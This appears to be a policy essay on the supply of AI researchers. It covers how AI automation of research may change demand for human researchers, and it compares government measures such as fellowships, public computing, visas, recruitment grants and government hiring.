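Most of the measurable effects of security limits are drawbacks, so a simple tally would make any security policy look bad. The tally would understate the benefits, because preventing a single theft could avert an enormous loss. A frontier model's weights are a file, and whoever copies them gets the result of a very expensive training run without needing the tacit knowledge of the people who carried it out.

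The security risk comes from the fairly small number of people with access to model weights or the most valuable code. A company can limit copying, require a second person to approve access and investigate unusual downloads, for citizens and foreigners alike. These measures annoy researchers and slow them down a little, but they don't drive anyone to a rival. The case for excluding all graduates of particular universities is much weaker. A 23-year-old from Harbin who applies for an American doctorate does not yet have access to company secrets and, if refused, will probably do the same research in China.

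## Whether AI that does research ends the shortage

Visas, security rules and training programmes matter to AI companies only as long as the companies need human researchers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents already do much of the work that a new recruit would have done two years ago. If agents take over the whole job, the shortage will end whatever governments do. If they take over only part of it, demand for people who can do the rest may grow.

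### Labour and computing power

AI research needs labour, from people or agents, and computing power for experiments. The two are substitutes if a company short of one can make do with more of the other. They are complements if it can't. Delivery drivers and vans are complements, because a company with ten vans has little use for a fiftieth driver. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

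F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much research effort grows when a company gets far more labour but no more chips, with γ at 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
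|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

At a σ of 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many agents the company runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as they should if the two are close substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee.

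Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because a company that trains bigger models may need bigger experiments to test ideas for them. Their estimate of σ was now −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

The two estimates differ because models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment got more expensive even as a unit of computing got cheaper relative to wages. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on computing. They were switching to a cheaper input if they were buying units of computing, but paying more for something they couldn't do without if they were buying experiments.

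Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with no direct figures for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company in every year, so they concede that the −0.10 could be badly wrong. The 2.58 fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when they calculated the price of computing differently. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), still calls the evidence on computing mixed.

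### How much faster research has become

The closest look inside a company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing used for training, and headcount. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

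According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the range widens to between 1.1 and 2.9 under other ways of analysing the tests, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, and many of the tests are becoming too easy to distinguish between good models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models.

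A doubling of the pace of progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers' work, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose better methods and more training computing normally contribute equally to progress. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, tripling the pace of new methods takes nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3.

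Cotra allows for methods improving only twice as fast, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten, because the easy ideas are found first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved this.

Her calculation depends on σ being 1. If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour could have tripled the pace with a fixed supply of chips for experiments. So either Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, or labour and computing are weaker complements than Whitfill and Wu's figure of −0.10 implies. The METR result is modest evidence for the second explanation, and would be much stronger evidence if METR could publish what it saw.

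Google DeepMind may be getting a similar benefit. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the company's recent progress and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But an executive's judgement is weaker evidence than METR's measured index, and a company can launch models more often without improving them any faster.

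### Why people may matter more before they matter less

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also reports that its model, Claude, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means the model did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. AI either collaborated with people or led on more than 90 percent of the work, and it did none of the work fully autonomously.

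Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude now leads 26 percent of internal AI R&D work"). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. A model may misjudge how much help it needed, so the rise since February is more informative than the exact figure of 26 percent.

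A model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows what partial automation could do to the value of human researchers. It gives a ceiling on research output when a company has unlimited AI labour but only people can do some of the tasks:

R = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−s))

Here L is the number of people, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The parameter s differs from σ, which compares labour with chips.

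| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if s is close to 0 | Ceiling if s is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The ceiling rises because people move to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the same staff can put ten times as much effort into each remaining one. The ceiling is also proportional to L, so adding one person raises it far more than when AI can do none of the tasks. Human researchers therefore become more and more valuable until AI can do the last task and the company no longer needs them, so the shortage could get much worse shortly before it ends.

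The first row also helps interpret Cotra's estimate. If only the AI-led 26 percent of the work had got faster, the speed-up could not exceed 1.8 times, so most of a tenfold speed-up would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together.

The model assumes that AI labour is free, but in practice agents need chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several things that could limit progress once labour no longer does: data, and computing for experiments, for training and for running the agents.

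### Which skills become less scarce

Coding is the clearest case. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, but that doesn't mean they get eight times as much done. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and half on other work, and each piece of code still requires the same amount of that other work. Even if coding took no time, output would only double. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raises output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Some of the extra code presumably tests ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before.

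AI is also starting to take over well-defined experiments. OpenAI's agents can already do some that would take a skilled researcher days, but people still have to decide what to test and how to interpret the results.

Agents that also chose experiments well could ease the shortage of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, getting steadily better at learning from small experiments would remove the bottleneck, though just being good at it would not. If agents kept finding ways to learn more from each chip, a company could use more labour without running short of chips.

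So far, though, models are poor at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals, asked researchers to rate them and built 92 pairs from the ratings. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would score 50 percent, and another human researcher an estimated 77 percent. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

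With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will quite often score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, so the difference between the original 60 and the later scores may be mostly chance. All are clearly below 77. Part of that gap may reflect researchers' shared habits of thought, since *TASTE* measures agreement with people and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. The test therefore can't show how well models would choose if they could try each idea first.

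Work that is slow or expensive to check will probably keep its value longest. Examples include choosing a direction whose merits nobody will know for a year, deciding whether a surprising result is real, and committing a large cluster to a design. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, similarly argues that agents across science will produce so many ideas that checking them becomes the bottleneck.

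AI will probably change some parts of systems engineers' work more than others. Agents can write and tune code for chips, where it is easy to tell whether a program runs faster. They will probably help less with faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together, because these are expensive to reproduce and a wrong diagnosis wastes the whole cluster's time. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

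Pay could become even more uneven. Rosen's superstars earned so much because their work could reach a huge audience at little extra cost. A researcher who directs 1,000 agents has the same advantage, because a slightly better choice of direction improves the work of every agent. Companies might no longer struggle to hire people who can carry out experiments, but find it harder than ever to hire people who can choose which experiments to run.

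### Learning without junior work

Today's research leaders mostly learned by doing the jobs that agents now do. An agent can run overnight the kind of small experiment that used to take a new researcher a week. Each company has a reason to use the agent instead of a trainee, who takes up supervisors' time and may leave for a rival once trained. If every company does the same, few people will have the experience to replace today's leaders.

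Data on junior hiring at frontier companies are thin, though DeepSeek has recently turned towards experienced engineers. There is more evidence from the wider software industry, though most of it is older. SignalFire found that large technology companies hired 25 percent fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between its late-2022 peak and July 2025, while older developers' employment held up. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of these declines.

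Early-career mathematicians are worried too. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unreleased model, so the share could well be higher now. However, worried people had more reason to respond, and the survey measures expectations rather than actual departures.

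AI companies hire and retrain people like these mathematicians, so if many leave academic work, companies will have more candidates for a few years. If students then no longer start mathematics doctorates, the candidates will run out later, much as in the supply equation with a long training lag.

Agents can also make learning faster. A trainee who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take gets ten times the practice, provided the company can spare the chips and somebody explains the mistakes. Faster releases also help. If a company released two generations of models a year instead of one, a trainee could see three through in 18 months instead of three years. But watching an agent make good choices doesn't replace making bad ones and having to explain them, so a company would have to let trainees make decisions that the agent could make better. A company in a close race may not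 want to spend the money to do that.

### Long training in a fast-changing field

The median American computer science doctorate takes 5.7 years, while the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. If the share kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028, when a student who started a doctorate in autumn 2027 would still be in the first year.

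Some forecasts predict even faster progress. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Others remain sceptical, as Mowshowitz acknowledges when surveying reactions to the METR assessment in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

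AI progress could also speed itself up. In three areas of AI research, returns to extra research labour are high enough for progress to keep accelerating if AI supplies the labour and nothing else runs short, according to estimates in the review that calls the evidence on computing mixed. The slow scenario could come about if something does run short, most likely chips for experiments. It could also come about if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the early ones. This is common in other industries, and it makes a steady rise to 100 percent automation a poor forecast.

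The two scenarios affect training very differently. Suppose automation has a fixed chance h each year of removing the need for the people a programme trains. The chance that employers still need them after L years is then (1 − h)^L.

| Yearly chance that automation ends the need | After 1 year of retraining | After a 5.7-year doctorate | After a doctorate and 3 years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (slow) | 97% | 84% | 77% |
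| 10% | 90% | 55% | 40% |
| 30% (fast) | 70% | 13% | 4% |

The percentages in the left-hand column are assumptions, and Todd's extrapolation would imply a figure well above 30 percent. If a programme returns five times its cost when employers still need its graduates, it breaks even when the chance of that need is 20 percent. For a doctorate, the chance is well above 20 percent in the slow scenario and below it in the fast one. For one year of retraining, it is at least 20 percent in all three rows.

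The calculation understates the value of doctorates in one respect, because it counts only work at frontier AI companies after graduation. Doctoral students do research while they study, and many graduates go into other fields. Students can also leave early or change subject if they see companies hiring fewer people.

A government that expects the fast scenario would save fairly little by shrinking its doctoral programmes now, even if the forecast proved right. If the forecast proved wrong, the country would be short of researchers for at least the length of a doctorate after the government reversed the cuts. There is less reason to start a new programme solely to supply frontier companies with researchers in 2033 than to keep existing programmes. The most anyone can say about those companies' needs that year is that they will probably want fewer people to run experiments and may not want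 people at all.

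## Other measures and how soon they work

Besides changing visa rules, a government can get more AI researchers by paying for doctorates and professorships, lending students chips, offering grants to researchers who move from abroad, or hiring researchers itself. The quickest measures mostly take people from another country or employer, while increasing the number of trained people in the world takes longer. The times in the table run from the day the money is available until the first student graduates or the first recruit starts work.

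| Measure | Public cost | Time to first effect | Does it enlarge the world's pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral fellowships | About $159,000 per American fellow | About 6 years | Yes, if the student would not have trained otherwise |
| New professorships | A salary and research costs for decades | About 7 years | Yes, by about one graduate a year per professor |
| Public computing | $135 million for the newest American programmes | Months | It improves training but adds few trainees |
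| Open work permits | Very little | Weeks or months | No |
| Recruitment grants | Roughly $200,000 to $1.2 million per person | 1 to 2 years | Not at first, though recruits later train students |
| Government research jobs | Up to about £167,000 a year each in Britain | Weeks or months | Hardly |
| Links with emigrants | Little | Years | Slightly |
| Local offices of foreign companies | From nothing to large subsidies | 1 to 2 years for jobs, perhaps 8 for a local competitor | Yes, if they train newcomers |

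### Fellowships and professors

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, pays its graduate fellows $37,000 a year for three years and gives their universities $16,000 a year towards tuition, so each fellow costs about $159,000. In April 2026 NSF awarded a record 2,599 fellowships, up from 1,500 the year before, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* (2026). NSF listed only 103 of them under AI or machine learning, though some fellows in mathematics or other parts of computing will move into AI later.

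Those 103 fellowships cost about $16 million, less than Anthropic spends on computing in four hours. A rich country could easily pay for ten times as many. But a fellowship adds a researcher only if the student would not otherwise have done a doctorate in AI, and many fellows are good enough that a department would have found money for them anyway. The department may or may not spend what it saves on another student. The fellowship also covers only about half of a typical doctorate, so a supervisor's research grant usually has to pay for the rest.

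Training more doctoral students requires more supervisors. Suppose a government pays for 100 new professors, each of whom takes on one doctoral student a year. If students take the median 5.7 years to graduate, the first finish nearly seven years after the professors arrive, and about 400 have graduated by year ten. The extra 100 doctorates a year equal about 5 percent of the 2,048 that North American departments reported in 2025. If the professors would otherwise have worked for AI companies, the companies lose them years before the first student graduates.

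American policy on this is unsettled. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would cut the agency's AI spending from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, and its graduate fellowships from $433 million to $247 million. NSF would support 13,000 graduate students across all fields instead of 40,200, and fund 7 percent of research proposals instead of 18 percent. It would still spend $150 million on its main award for young professors.

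Congress may well refuse, as it did for 2026, when the administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress gave it $8.75 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* again supports NSF's core research and the training of scientists. The uncertainty still does some harm, because a professor who admits a student this winter has to plan for about six years of funding before Congress has settled the first year's.

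The administration is also offering new money for AI in scientific research, but a chemist who uses AI to search for new materials does not learn to train a frontier model by doing so. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports the pledge alongside a warning from the White House's senior science adviser that total federal research funding will probably fall in 2027.

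### Public computing

Giving students access to computing works faster than fellowships, because it helps people who are already partly trained. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads, gives American researchers and students free access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026).

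The pilot has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the pilot had reached 6,000 students by early 2026. Many of the projects apply AI to other problems, such as identifying crop pests or planning cancer treatment, so the number of users overstates how many people are learning to build large models.

NSF offered $35 million for a centre to run the resource, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF has about $100 million more for state and regional hubs, enough for 8 to 25 of them at the typical award of $4 million to $12 million over five years.

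At roughly $30,000 a chip, a hub that spent all of its $12 million on chips could buy 400. At the fault rate Meta saw when training Llama 3, a cluster of that size would be interrupted about once every five days. A student on a two-year master's course could see about 140 interruptions, compared with about three on an eight-chip server. In practice a hub would offer less, because it also has to pay for staff, buildings and power, and many users would share the chips. It would still give future systems engineers much better practice than most universities can, though it would not teach them to run 16,000 chips.

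The programme's future depends on yearly budgets. FedScoop reported that bills to write NAIRR into law had failed to pass, so a later administration could close it fairly easily.

### Paying to train other people's employees

The usual objection to this spending is that taxpayers pay for training and private companies benefit. Industry hires about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, and the companies that most want them are among the richest in the world.

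Yet if governments stopped paying, companies would probably replace only part of the training, because rivals can hire away the people a company trains. Students also do research for the public while they train, and they bear part of the cost by living on $37,000 a year. A researcher who later earns $1 million a year owes roughly $300,000 of it in federal income tax, nearly twice the cost of the fellowship. Only part of that tax is a return on the fellowship, because someone so able would probably have earned a good salary in another field and paid tax on that.

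The objection is stronger when graduates leave the country. In Carnegie's count, 89 percent of NeurIPS authors with American first degrees worked in the United States, while only 60 percent of those with European first degrees worked in Europe. If fellows stayed at the same rates, the $159,000 fellowship would cost about $179,000 for each researcher who stayed in the United States and $265,000 for each one who stayed in Europe.

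Governments can recover some of the money. NSF plans to ask companies to share the cost of graduate fellowships. In return, students would do apprenticeships on research the companies sponsor. NSF already runs research centres that universities share with companies. More than 2,000 students work in them each year, and member companies hire about 30 percent of them after training. Fees that employers pay for H-1B visas fund another $113 million of scholarships. Singapore requires many holders of government science scholarships to work there for several years or repay the money. This keeps people in the country, but it may put off the best applicants, who have other offers. The objection therefore justifies making companies contribute rather than training fewer people.

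### Recruiting from abroad

Canada showed in July 2023 how quickly a government can attract interest from foreign workers. It offered three-year open work permits, which let people work for almost any employer, to holders of American H-1B visas. Applicants filled all 10,000 places within two days. But many had good reasons to apply even if they did not plan to move soon. An Indian engineer facing a wait of decades for an American green card could get a Canadian permit for a few hundred dollars and keep it as a fallback. The scheme also covered every H-1B occupation, so it is weak evidence about elite researchers.

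Other governments offer money. Britain launched a £54 million Global Talent Fund in 2025 to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and members of their teams, or £675,000 to £900,000 each, including research costs. It also set up a taskforce to approach promising people directly. Its Global Talent visa needs no job offer and has no cap, so recruits do not have to wait for a lottery. Canada's budget of November 2025 set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit over 1,000 researchers. The European Union's Choose Europe programme has €500 million for 2025 to 2027, spread across 27 countries and all scientific fields.

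These programmes are too new to judge, and they started in a poor year for migration. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) estimates that the number of people with AI skills who moved between countries fell by 12 percent in 2025, to about 315,000. Canada's and Britain's shares of skilled migrants have been shrinking for years, while the United Arab Emirates' share has been growing. BCG counts anyone who lists at least one skill from a long list, which includes using some ordinary data software, so hardly any of the 315,000 could lead part of a training run.

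China's K visa for young scientists and engineers, introduced in October 2025, also requires no job offer. China has far more experience with recruitment grants, and one of its schemes is among the few that researchers have tested properly.

### The Young Thousand Talents scheme

China created the Young Thousand Talents scheme in 2010 to bring back promising scientists from abroad. Each recruit got a tax-free 500,000 yuan and a grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan to start a laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*. Together, the two payments come to roughly $210,000 to $500,000.

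Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated the scheme in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing...* (Science, 2023). They studied scientists who received offers in the first four rounds, of whom 339 accepted and 73 refused and stayed abroad. They first compared the recruits' earlier work with that of young scientists in the United States. They then matched the recruits with Chinese scientists who had stayed abroad but had similar early publications and had earned doctorates at the same universities, in the same fields and at about the same time.

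The recruits were good but mostly not the very best. As a group they ranked at about the top 15th percentile, according to *HKU Business School examines the effectiveness and implications of the talent recruitment* (2023), a summary from Wang's own university, the University of Hong Kong. Scientists in the top 10 percent were less likely to accept an offer. Most recruits were postdocs or research fellows who lacked the money to run their own research abroad, and few had a post that could lead to a permanent professorship. The scheme also attracted very few non-Chinese people, according to Physics World.

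After they returned, the recruits published more than their matches abroad. The gain was especially large in papers they published as last author, partly because a postdoc who gets a laboratory usually becomes the last author on its papers. The study attributes most of the gain to bigger budgets and teams. The matching can't rule out that people who accepted were already more ambitious than people with similar records who stayed abroad. But if money and independence were the main causes, another country could get much the same result by giving young scientists their own laboratories.

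Returning scientists may also help the people around them. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions, summarizes a 2026 working paper that followed authors in leading chemistry, physics and life-science journals. The number returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. When a scientist in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of that scientist’s work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent after three years.

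The paper also links one additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17 percent gain among colleagues who had never worked with a returnee. That is surprisingly large for one person's effect. Institutions that were already improving probably attracted more returnees, which would exaggerate the estimate. The benefits were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and returning life scientists did worse than similar people who had stayed in America.

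Neither study covers AI companies, and a grant pays for much less research in frontier AI than in chemistry. At $30,000 a chip, even the largest start-up grant would have bought only about 14 chips. A government is unlikely to attract a leading researcher from OpenAI with such a grant. It has a better chance with a talented postdoc who wants to choose what to work on and who can later train others.

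### Hiring researchers into government

Governments also need their own researchers to test frontier models and check what companies tell them. The UK AI Security Institute pays most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. At the top level, £74,605 of the £145,000 is base salary and the rest is a technical allowance. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of base salary into a pension, which brings the top package to about £167,000.

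OpenAI's London office spent an average of £2.3 million per member of staff in 2025, about 14 times the institute's top package. OpenAI's average had roughly doubled since 2024, but the institute's highest salary has not kept up. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, an advertisement from about a year earlier, also offers a maximum of £145,000.

Slow hiring was another disadvantage. The candidates the institute wanted were used to starting a job within a week of applying, while British civil service posts normally require an open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, the institute asked for help in 2024, and the commission let it fill a limited number of posts without a competition. In return, the institute had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report on whom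 it hired. The commission later raised the limit and extended the approach to other organisations. Such exceptions make hiring easier but do less to keep people, because the appointments are for a fixed period.

Security checks can still cause delay. The institute may accept applicants of any nationality, but the earlier advertisement required a clearance normally given only to people who have lived in Britain for at least two years. Even an excellent researcher in San Francisco could not have filled that post quickly.

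Despite the pay, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers are evidently willing to give up a great deal of money for this work. The institute's leadership has been less stable. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An interim director ran the institute earlier in the year. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But leadership changes are a poor guide to how long ordinary researchers stay.

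The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's technical standards agency. Most federal salaries cannot exceed about $200,000, less than two months' pay for the average Anthropic employee. The centre has also had to recruit during political upheaval. Its first director left in February 2025, the same month the press reported that the agency was preparing to dismiss many recent hires. That June, the Trump administration renamed the centre and changed its mission. Federal agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profits, but not from companies, for up to four years on their existing salaries.

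When governments hire AI researchers, they take a few people from elsewhere and do little to enlarge the pool. But an institute needs perhaps a hundred researchers, so a government can staff one without solving the general shortage.

### Emigrants and foreign laboratories

A smaller country may be unable to outbid the United States for its own graduates, but it might still learn from those who leave. The economist William Kerr tested this in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (2008), using inventors' names to guess their ethnicity. Inventors abroad cited patents by US inventors of their own ethnicity 30 to 50 percent more often than patents by other US inventors. Emigrants therefore seem to pass knowledge home. But an emigrant at OpenAI can legally share much less than an inventor with a published patent.

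*Brain Drain or Brain Bank?* (2011), by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues, used patent citations to test whether India gained more from inventors abroad than it would have from the same people at home. It did not for the average invention, but emigrants were more useful for India's most important inventions. A country with few researchers of its own would probably gain less from emigrants, because it has fewer people at home who can use their knowledge.

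Emigrants who return can also pass on tacit knowledge, but few return in any one year. About 23 percent of the 590 Korean-trained authors in Carnegie's sample worked abroad, which suggests about 340 people across the whole conference. If they came home at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found among Chinese researchers in America, 10 percent over six years, South Korea would get back roughly six a year. A recruitment grant might raise that number, but the total would still be small compared with the number of researchers the country trains.

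Those few may still matter if they manage others. Prithwiraj Choudhury's *Return Migration and Geography of Innovation in MNEs* (2016) studied the Indian research centre of a large American technology company. The company assigned new graduates to managers regardless of ability, so it was close to random which graduates worked for managers who had returned from America. The graduates who did obtained more American patents than the others. A returnee at a foreign company's local office can therefore train people who have never left the country, although the company owns the patents.

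The knowledge reaches local companies when staff leave to join or start them. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 four researchers there designed ResNet, an image-recognition network whose paper became one of the most cited in AI. Three of them went on to Chinese companies, and the fourth moved to Facebook (now Meta) in California. Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and DeepMind opened one there in 2018. In 2023 two researchers from Meta and one from DeepMind founded Mistral, now the best-known European developer of language models.

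Many cities with a foreign laboratory have produced nothing like Mistral. Paris and Beijing also had strong universities and investors willing to fund a start-up. In Zurich, Lucas Beyer and two colleagues went from Google to OpenAI and then to Meta, so they worked for American companies throughout. A local office can also do harm by hiring the professors who would have taught the next class. A government that subsidises such an office could ask the company to let its researchers keep part-time university posts and take on doctoral students. That would keep some of the training in the country even if every researcher went on working for an American company.
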